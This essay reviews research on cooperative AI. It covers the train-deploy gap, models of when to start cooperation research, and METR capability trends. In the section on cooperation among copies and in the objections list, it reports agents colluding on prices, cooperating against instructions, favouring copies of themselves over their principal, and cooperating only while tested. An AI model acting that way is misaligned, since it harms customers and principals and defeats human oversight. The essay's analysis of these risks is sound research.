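Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI ignores what makes cooperation necessary. They call this approach solipsistic, after the belief that only one's own mind exists, because it treats other people and systems as a fixed background. In their imagined example, set on a Friday in 2027, three rival assistants in San Francisco make phantom restaurant bookings to keep their users' options open, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although every system does its job, hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables in "full" restaurants stand empty.

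Trivedi and colleagues find three assumptions behind this approach. The first, *exogeneity*, is that the environment does not depend on what the system does. The second, *stationarity*, is that the world after release will resemble the world in training and testing. The third, *singleton framing*, is that the system is the only decision-maker and everyone else is something to predict, like the weather. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of text, then against a fixed model of human preferences, and then measure it on fixed tests. None of these changes in response to the system.

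In the standard mathematics of decisions over time, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy, π, does not affect these probabilities. After release, people, institutions and other algorithms see what the policy does and adapt. The probabilities become P_π(s′ | s, a), which do depend on π. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity, meaning change that the system itself brings about. They define the train-test-deploy gap as

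Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π),

where J_train is the total reward to expect from the policy if the world stays as it was in the historical data, and J_deploy is the total to expect once others have responded.

Suppose farm A trains a pump agent on records of neighbours who always held back. Let f be the share of days on which the agent pumps freely. According to the records, it should earn 5f + 3(1 − f), or 3 + 2f, a day. But after release the neighbours start to pump freely as often as the agent does, so it actually earns 3 − f − f².

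| Share of days pumping freely | Daily earnings predicted in training | Daily earnings after neighbours respond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Training pushes f towards 1, and real earnings fall as it rises. Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining if the small change that most improves its results in training makes its results after release worse. In symbols, the condition is

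∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0,

where ∇ stands for the slope. In this example the slopes are 2 and −1 − 2f, so the condition always holds. When f is 0, pumping slightly more brings a direct gain at a rate of 2, but the neighbours' response costs the farm 3.

The paper proves that this happens whenever others' responses harm the system and are strong enough to outweigh the direct gain, a condition that comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the neighbours responded only a third as strongly, the loss at that point would be 1 instead of 3, and pumping more would still bring a net gain. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke stronger responses, because they exploit others more thoroughly, but do not measure this.

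The paper gives many examples of such responses. Drivers may change how they drive when insurers monitor them, people who habitually use satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and automated bidders adapt to one another in advertising auctions. These examples show that the world responds to technology, but not how large the gap is for current AI agents, or that the gap usually makes them less cooperative.

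A new system can also move a society from one equilibrium to another. Trivedi and colleagues define a system's equilibrium selection risk as welfare in the old equilibrium minus welfare in the new one. If a new agent ended a lasting truce at the well and both farms pumped freely from then on, the risk would be 6 − 2 = 4 a day. They define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so it can't be a skill of any single system. Abilities such as understanding a partner or making a credible promise can still help that process, so the definition is not an argument against training them.

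To remedy this, they propose testing AI systems with partners that adapt, designing institutions along with the systems, and preserving people's ability to decide for themselves. Some training already departs from the three assumptions. Weis and colleagues, for example, trained agents with partners that included other learners. Methods like this could narrow the gap, but companies would have to use them for agents that will meet strangers.

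### Whether competition or capability will be enough

One opposing view is that competition produces cooperation by itself, since users will abandon systems that nobody can work with. Trivedi and colleagues reply that competition favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly and can be identified, when there are ways to reward and punish them, and when the process works before too much damage accumulates. AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies.

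The simulated market in CoopEval fits this reply, because competition between models strengthened whatever behavior the rules already rewarded, which was cooperation when there were contracts and defection when there was no such mechanism. But the paper may exaggerate how badly AI fails its conditions. Many agents belong to known companies that need to keep their customers, and payment services such as Mastercard's already identify agents.

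Trivedi and colleagues dispute the view that a sufficiently capable system could predict how everyone would respond and plan accordingly, because predictions change behaviour. Investors who spot a pattern in share prices trade on it until it disappears, and an agent that models an opponent who is modelling it must stop the regress somewhere. A simpler objection is that the two pump agents in the prisoner's dilemma would still earn only 1 each if they predicted each other perfectly.

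The paper also cites language models' failures to coordinate and their unforgiving retaliation in repeated games. That evidence is becoming dated, because newer models have done better at several kinds of teamwork and at ending conflicts. Anthropic's own tests found many of these gains, but the company still concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". Its models could recognize in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

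The gains across generations don't settle the question, because companies do not publish how much multi-agent training each model received. The gains might come from general ability, which would support the default view, or from that special training. Affonso's comparison of 25 models also found no consistent rise in willingness to cooperate.

The opposing view closest to Christiano's is that existing laws and institutions are enough. Trivedi and colleagues object that a capable AI system can study the rules and find gaps faster than regulators can close them. They add that cars became safe partly through design changes such as seatbelts and crumple zones, because suing manufacturers after accidents was not enough. Christiano could reply that regulators will have AI too, and that laws required many of those design changes. On that reading, institutions can work well, but someone has to develop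 safety measures before laws can require them.

Trivedi and colleagues answer three further objections:

- Some people think developers can simply train models to be cooperative. The paper replies that current methods rely on a fixed set of human judgements, while people and other systems will look for ways to exploit whatever the model has learned. A model may also cooperate only while it is being tested.
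- A single well-aligned system might be safer than many interacting ones. The paper replies that even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and other software.
- AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. The paper replies that recommendation and pricing algorithms have already done measurable harm, and that a technology is hard to change by the time its damage is undeniable.

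The reply about training is less convincing now that companies do train agents together. But that training mostly prepares agents to work with other agents that have the same owner.

### Cooperation among copies

AI agents sometimes cooperate without being asked to, but often they are copies of one model acting against the wishes of the people in charge. Claude agents matched one another's prices without communicating, and the agents in OpenAI's July test worked together when each was supposed to work alone. These cases are evidence that models can cooperate. They give little support to the view that AI systems will learn to cooperate without special effort, because the joint gains went to the agents' own group, or to sellers at their customers' expense.

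Anderson warns that a group of agents may be less safe than its members. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept human correction can form a group that does not. This is relevant to Christiano's argument, which assumes that each AI system is aligned with somebody. Copies of the same model also tend to fail together, so Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

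Copies will also bargain with each other if one company's model serves both buyer and seller. In *Project Deal*, an employee told her agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going "to a fellow Claude". The buyer had approved the purchase, and nothing suggests that the seller lost by it. But an agent that lowered its price because it preferred dealing with copies of itself would be cooperating with its co-player at its principal's expense. Market pressure might not correct this, because the people in Anthropic's experiment hardly noticed when their agent got a worse price, though customers will notice if their agent never closes a deal.

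## How should one decide when to act if the timing is uncertain?

Even if AI systems will not learn to cooperate without deliberate work, that work need not start at once. When to start depends on three dates that nobody knows:

- The *capability date* is when AI agents become able enough for their dealings with one another to matter to society at large.
- The *closing date* is when the arrangements those agents rely on become too costly to change.
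- The *starting date* is the latest date on which research can begin and still be ready before the closing date.

If contracts between agents will be hard to change from the start of 2032, and a safe form of contract needs three years of research and two of negotiation, work has to begin by the start of 2027. If the date when contracts become hard to change is uncertain, starting earlier raises the chance of finishing in time. Suppose that date is equally likely to fall in any year from 2028 to 2037. Five years of work that begins in January 2027 has a 60% chance of finishing in time, while the same work begun in January 2030 has a 30% chance.

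Capable agents could arrive before or after the rules become hard to change. If they arrive before, researchers can study the real problem while the rules are still easy to change, so it makes sense to save some effort for that period. If they arrive after, they will inherit rules that people designed for much simpler agents.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, change is easy, but "the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what will go wrong, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (both quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

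Agent identity is at an early stage. Designers can still choose how one agent proves its identity to another, but agents with different owners interact so rarely that nobody knows which frauds will be common. In ten years the frauds may be obvious, but the identity system may be built into every bank's software and hard to change.

Waiting for more information does not always lead to a better decision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. A regulator that acts early must rely on limited evidence, but one that waits for fuller evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. Acting early can also go wrong. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) notes that some early efforts to regulate cyberspace overreached. It adds that AI, unlike space travel, mostly changes activities that existing authorities govern,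 so lawmakers have less to create from scratch.

In response to the dilemma, Collingridge recommended small, cheap trials and technologies flexible enough to correct. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives similar advice on AI policy, proposing that lawmakers treat each policy as provisional and plan from the outset how to revise it or roll it back.

This advice is harder to apply to cooperation than to most technologies, because a promise works by being hard to revise. If either farm at the well could cancel their contract overnight, the other could not rely on it. A contract that binds both farms until a fixed review date is a compromise.

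### A model of waiting

Suppose a team wants to develop a safe way for agents with different owners to make binding agreements. If it works now, it has a 30% chance of success. If it waits until capable agents exist, it will understand the problem better and have a 60% chance, but only if the window is still open, meaning that people can still adopt the result at a reasonable cost. Let w be the chance that the window stays open until the later work is finished. Waiting succeeds with probability 0.6w, so it is better than working now only if

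0.6w > 0.3, or w > 0.5.

In general, waiting is worthwhile only if w, the probability that the window will still be open, exceeds the early chance of success divided by the later one. If, in a hypothetical case, the window has a 15% chance of closing each year, the probability that it is still open is 52% after four years and 44% after five. Doubling the team's chance of success would therefore justify waiting only if it took no more than about four years.

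The team may be able to work now and, if that fails and the window is still open, try again later. If the two attempts are independent, the total chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6w, or 0.3 + 0.42w. But both attempts might fail for the same reason, such as companies refusing to share the necessary information. In the extreme case, whatever could succeed now would also succeed later, and the total chance is only 0.3 + 0.3w.

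| Chance the window stays open | Work now only | Wait | Both, independent | Both, same causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 51% | 45% |
| 80% | 30% | 48% | 64% | 54% |

Trying twice always gives the best chance of success, but it costs more. Suppose success is worth 100 and each attempt costs 10. Working now is worth 30 − 10 = 20. Waiting is worth w × (60 − 10) = 50w, because the team spends nothing if the window has closed. Waiting is therefore better once w exceeds 0.4, compared with 0.5 when costs are ignored. If the later attempt costs 30, because there are more users to persuade, waiting is worth 30w and the threshold rises to two thirds.

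Suppose each attempt costs 10 and w is the probability that the window stays open. Waiting and trying once is worth 50w. Trying both early and late is worth 20 + 0.7 × 50w, or 20 + 35w, if the attempts are independent, which is more than 50w for any w. If the attempts fail for the same reasons, trying twice is worth 20 + 23w, and waiting is better when w is above about 0.74. Early work is therefore worse than waiting only when the window will probably stay open and the early work adds little to what later work would achieve anyway.

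Early work may also teach the team something. If the window has a 50% chance of staying open (w = 0.5) and a failed first attempt raises the later chance of success from 60% to 70%, trying both early and late succeeds 54.5% of the time instead of 51%. But a failed attempt can also do damage, for instance by leaving behind a poor standard that everyone adopts. If w is 0.9, waiting succeeds 54% of the time, and trying early as well lowers the overall chance of success if an early failure has more than about a 37% chance of closing the window. This risk is small for an experiment that nobody outside a laboratory uses, but considerable for a published standard.

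### How fast capability is growing

The best evidence about timing concerns the capability date. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at this rate would raise that to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

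For timing, the rate of growth matters more than the exact level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift any predicted date by only about four months.

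A date projected from the trend can still mislead, because equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

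Horizons in real work may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work doubled as fast as those on METR's tasks, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections, so the delay may be longer and still increasing.

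Part of the explanation is that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though METR reports that they are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

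When two agents cooperate, a computer can check whether their code runs when merged, but not whether a bargain was fair or a threat was acceptable. Agents could therefore become very effective negotiators some time before anyone can train them to judge the terms well.

### The record of forecasts

People who waited for AI to matter have mostly had less time than they expected. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey,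 the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

These misses are less independent than they look. In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so these forecasts missed for the same reason. Forecasters who looked only one year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But on a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 62%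 and the actual score was 82%.

Corrections to forecasts can also overshoot. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

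The most accurate forecasts were about the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Capability can therefore advance very quickly without people reorganising their work around it at the same speed. This matters for cooperation because arrangements become harder to change as they are used, and Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few organisations connected their agents with anyone else's. There is no equivalent of METR's chart for the closing date. An unexpected AI advance in mathematics is evidence that the capability date may be near, but it is little help in predicting how soon contracts between agents will be hard to change.

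AI could also speed up AI research, which would bring the capability date closer. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company's data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

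Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. Ord spoke before METR's assessment appeared, which may explain part of the disagreement, but he also doubts that AI's contribution to AI research will set off a runaway process at all. When informed people disagree this much, a plan should not depend on one of them being right.

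### Leaving the research to AI

If AI will soon do research better and faster than people, it seems wasteful to use scarce human effort on it now. The best evidence for this argument is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that do alignment research. Each agent worked on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It searched the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip to try to improve the model's scores on public safety tests.

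The agents found methods that substantially reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and their methods did less well. The agents did no better when given human ideas to start from. Eight hours is a short time for research, so these results do not show that the agents could replace a longer research programme.

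A more important limit is that every failure in the study already had a good public test. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such failures and left out problems whose answers people struggle to judge, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. They cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on those problems because people might not notice their mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although many failures are easy to count.

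Cooperation currently lies somewhere between the two. Some of its failures are easy to count, such as broken promises and merged code that does not run. But in a test where most partners hold back no matter what others do, an automated researcher that maximised the score would find the agent that always pumps freely, and faster research would only find it sooner. Before people can leave the search for training methods to AI, somebody has to build tests in which a high score means that the agent cooperates.

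AI also does not speed up all of the necessary work equally. In the contract example, three years of research and two of negotiation put the starting date at the beginning of 2027. If AI made the research ten times faster, the whole project would take 2.3 years instead of five, and the starting date would move to late 2029. Faster research would still leave two years of negotiation, though AI might shorten that as well. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that AI mediators could handle more parties and more possible compromises than people can. Its author is unsure, however, what currently slows negotiations down.

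Another reason to wait is that today's methods may not work on future systems. The same Forethought article points out that developers can train a model to behave well in situations they can present to it, but this behavior may not carry over to strange future situations in which people no longer have full control. Early work that explains why a method succeeds is likely to stay useful longer than work that only tunes a particular model. Opponent shaping, for example, needed a method that used less compute for large language models, but the idea behind it still applied.

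### What to start first

Ord set out a general way to sort such tasks in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. One reason to work later is that people can see a problem more clearly as it gets closer. Other considerations favour working earlier. A large effort is harder to redirect than a small one, so it helps to choose its direction early. Training researchers and expanding a field bring benefits for years afterwards. Some work also has what Ord calls serial depth: its steps must follow one another, so extra people cannot make it much faster. Ord recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth over the next decade. That decade has passed, and anyone following the advice today would have to guess how much time is left.

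In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that deep uncertainty about AI's arrival matters even more for what people do together than for what any one person should do. A community can divide its work among several possible timelines in a way that a single researcher cannot. The waiting model can show roughly how. Suppose a funder faces many separate problems, and the share it solves grows with the square root of the money it spends, so that the first grants achieve the most. If it spends a fraction x of its budget now and keeps the rest, it can expect to solve

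0.3√x + 0.6w√(1 − x).

This is largest when x = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36w²). If w is 0.5, the funder should spend half its money now. If w is 0.8, it should still spend about 28% now, even though waiting would be clearly better for a team that could make only one attempt. Spreading the work over time helps because the best early projects are worth more than the least promising late ones.

The Cooperative AI Foundation aims for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. Its 2024 strategy was to start with a broad range of activities, learn what works, and then make bolder bets on promising solutions. That order makes sense when there is time for both stages. But the foundation has since found that advanced agents are arriving sooner than it expected, which is a reason to make some of the bolder bets before it has finished learning what works.

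Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* mostly proposes things people could set up now. One is software for coordination, much of which could use existing models. For example, a trusted program could inspect two parties' secrets and report only whether each is keeping an agreement, which could help with arms control. Another is an independent organisation to make deals with AI systems that may have goals of their own. It would never lie to an AI system, would honour small deals publicly, and could hold money in escrow. A record of honesty and kept deals cannot be built quickly, so it has a great deal of serial depth.

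Forethought makes a similar point about data for training AI to reason about strategy and philosophy, where correct answers are scarce and even experts disagree about the quality of an argument. It estimates that useful training would need dozens of times more human judgements than an existing collection of rated arguments contains. Judgements about whether a settlement between two agents was fair would probably be just as slow to collect.

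The table sorts tasks by whether they need an early start. The last column is a judgement based on the reasons given, and better evidence could change it.

| Task | Reason to start early | Reason to wait | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with unfamiliar partners, and human judgements of fairness | Automated researchers will need them, and judgements take time to collect | Models outgrow tests | Now |
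| A record of honouring deals with AI systems | Trust takes years to earn | Few current systems have stable goals to bargain over | Now, on a small scale |
| Agent identity and ways to amend contracts | Designs are still unsettled | Needs may change | Now, with review dates |
| Surrogate goals, which redirect threats to something harmless | Trials show whether such goals survive further training | Results may not carry over to new models | Small trials now |
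| Training methods for particular models | Few | They date quickly, and AI can search for them | Later |
| Detailed rules for dividing gains between agents | Few, until such dealings are common | A poor rule could harden | Later, unless dealings spread quickly |

Most of the tasks to start now either will stay slow even if research speeds up or can be abandoned with little loss. Detailed rules for dividing gains fit neither description, and they would benefit most from experience that does not yet exist.

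### Signs that should change the decision

A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. One that appears two years before the closing date comes too late for a project that needs five. Funders therefore need signs that appear well before arrangements become hard to change, and should decide in advance what they will do when one appears.

METR's judgement tasks are a better guide to the capability date than another doubling of the time horizon. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, people could expect AI to help with the parts of cooperation research that have no automatic test. The gap Naam describes between time horizons on benchmarks and in companies' real work is also worth following. If the real-work horizons started to catch up, agents would probably take on longer and more independent jobs soon afterwards.

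Signs of the closing date are easier to observe than to predict:

- Agents with different owners make up a growing share of commercial dealings.
- Insurance policies, court rules or procurement contracts name a particular agent protocol.
- Many users still run the old version of a protocol a year after its replacement.
- Maintainers give up a change they believe is right because too many systems depend on the existing design.

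The last of these is the clearest because it would show directly how hard change is. But the July rebuilding of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, went smoothly, which is evidence that change is still manageable. If the next major revision goes as smoothly, funders can be more confident that there is time to correct early mistakes.

The starting date depends on how long the work takes, which researchers can measure from their own projects. They could record how many months pass between a method's publication and its first use in a commercial agent, and how often results from one generation of models hold in the next. If most results didn't hold, it would make sense to move money from training methods to tests and institutions. If automated researchers produced methods that worked with partners not seen in training, more of the research could safely wait.

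A funder should rarely change its decision because of one sign, but a few can be enough. Suppose it puts the chance that the window will stay open at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Insurers then start writing one protocol into their policies, and the funder thinks this is twice as likely if the window is going to close. The odds fall to 7 to 6, or 54%. A second, independent sign of the same strength lowers them to 7 to 12, or 37%. In the simplest version of the waiting model, where the threshold is 50%, the first sign leaves the decision unchanged and the second reverses it. If both signs resulted from a single large company's choice of protocol, they would count as little more than one.
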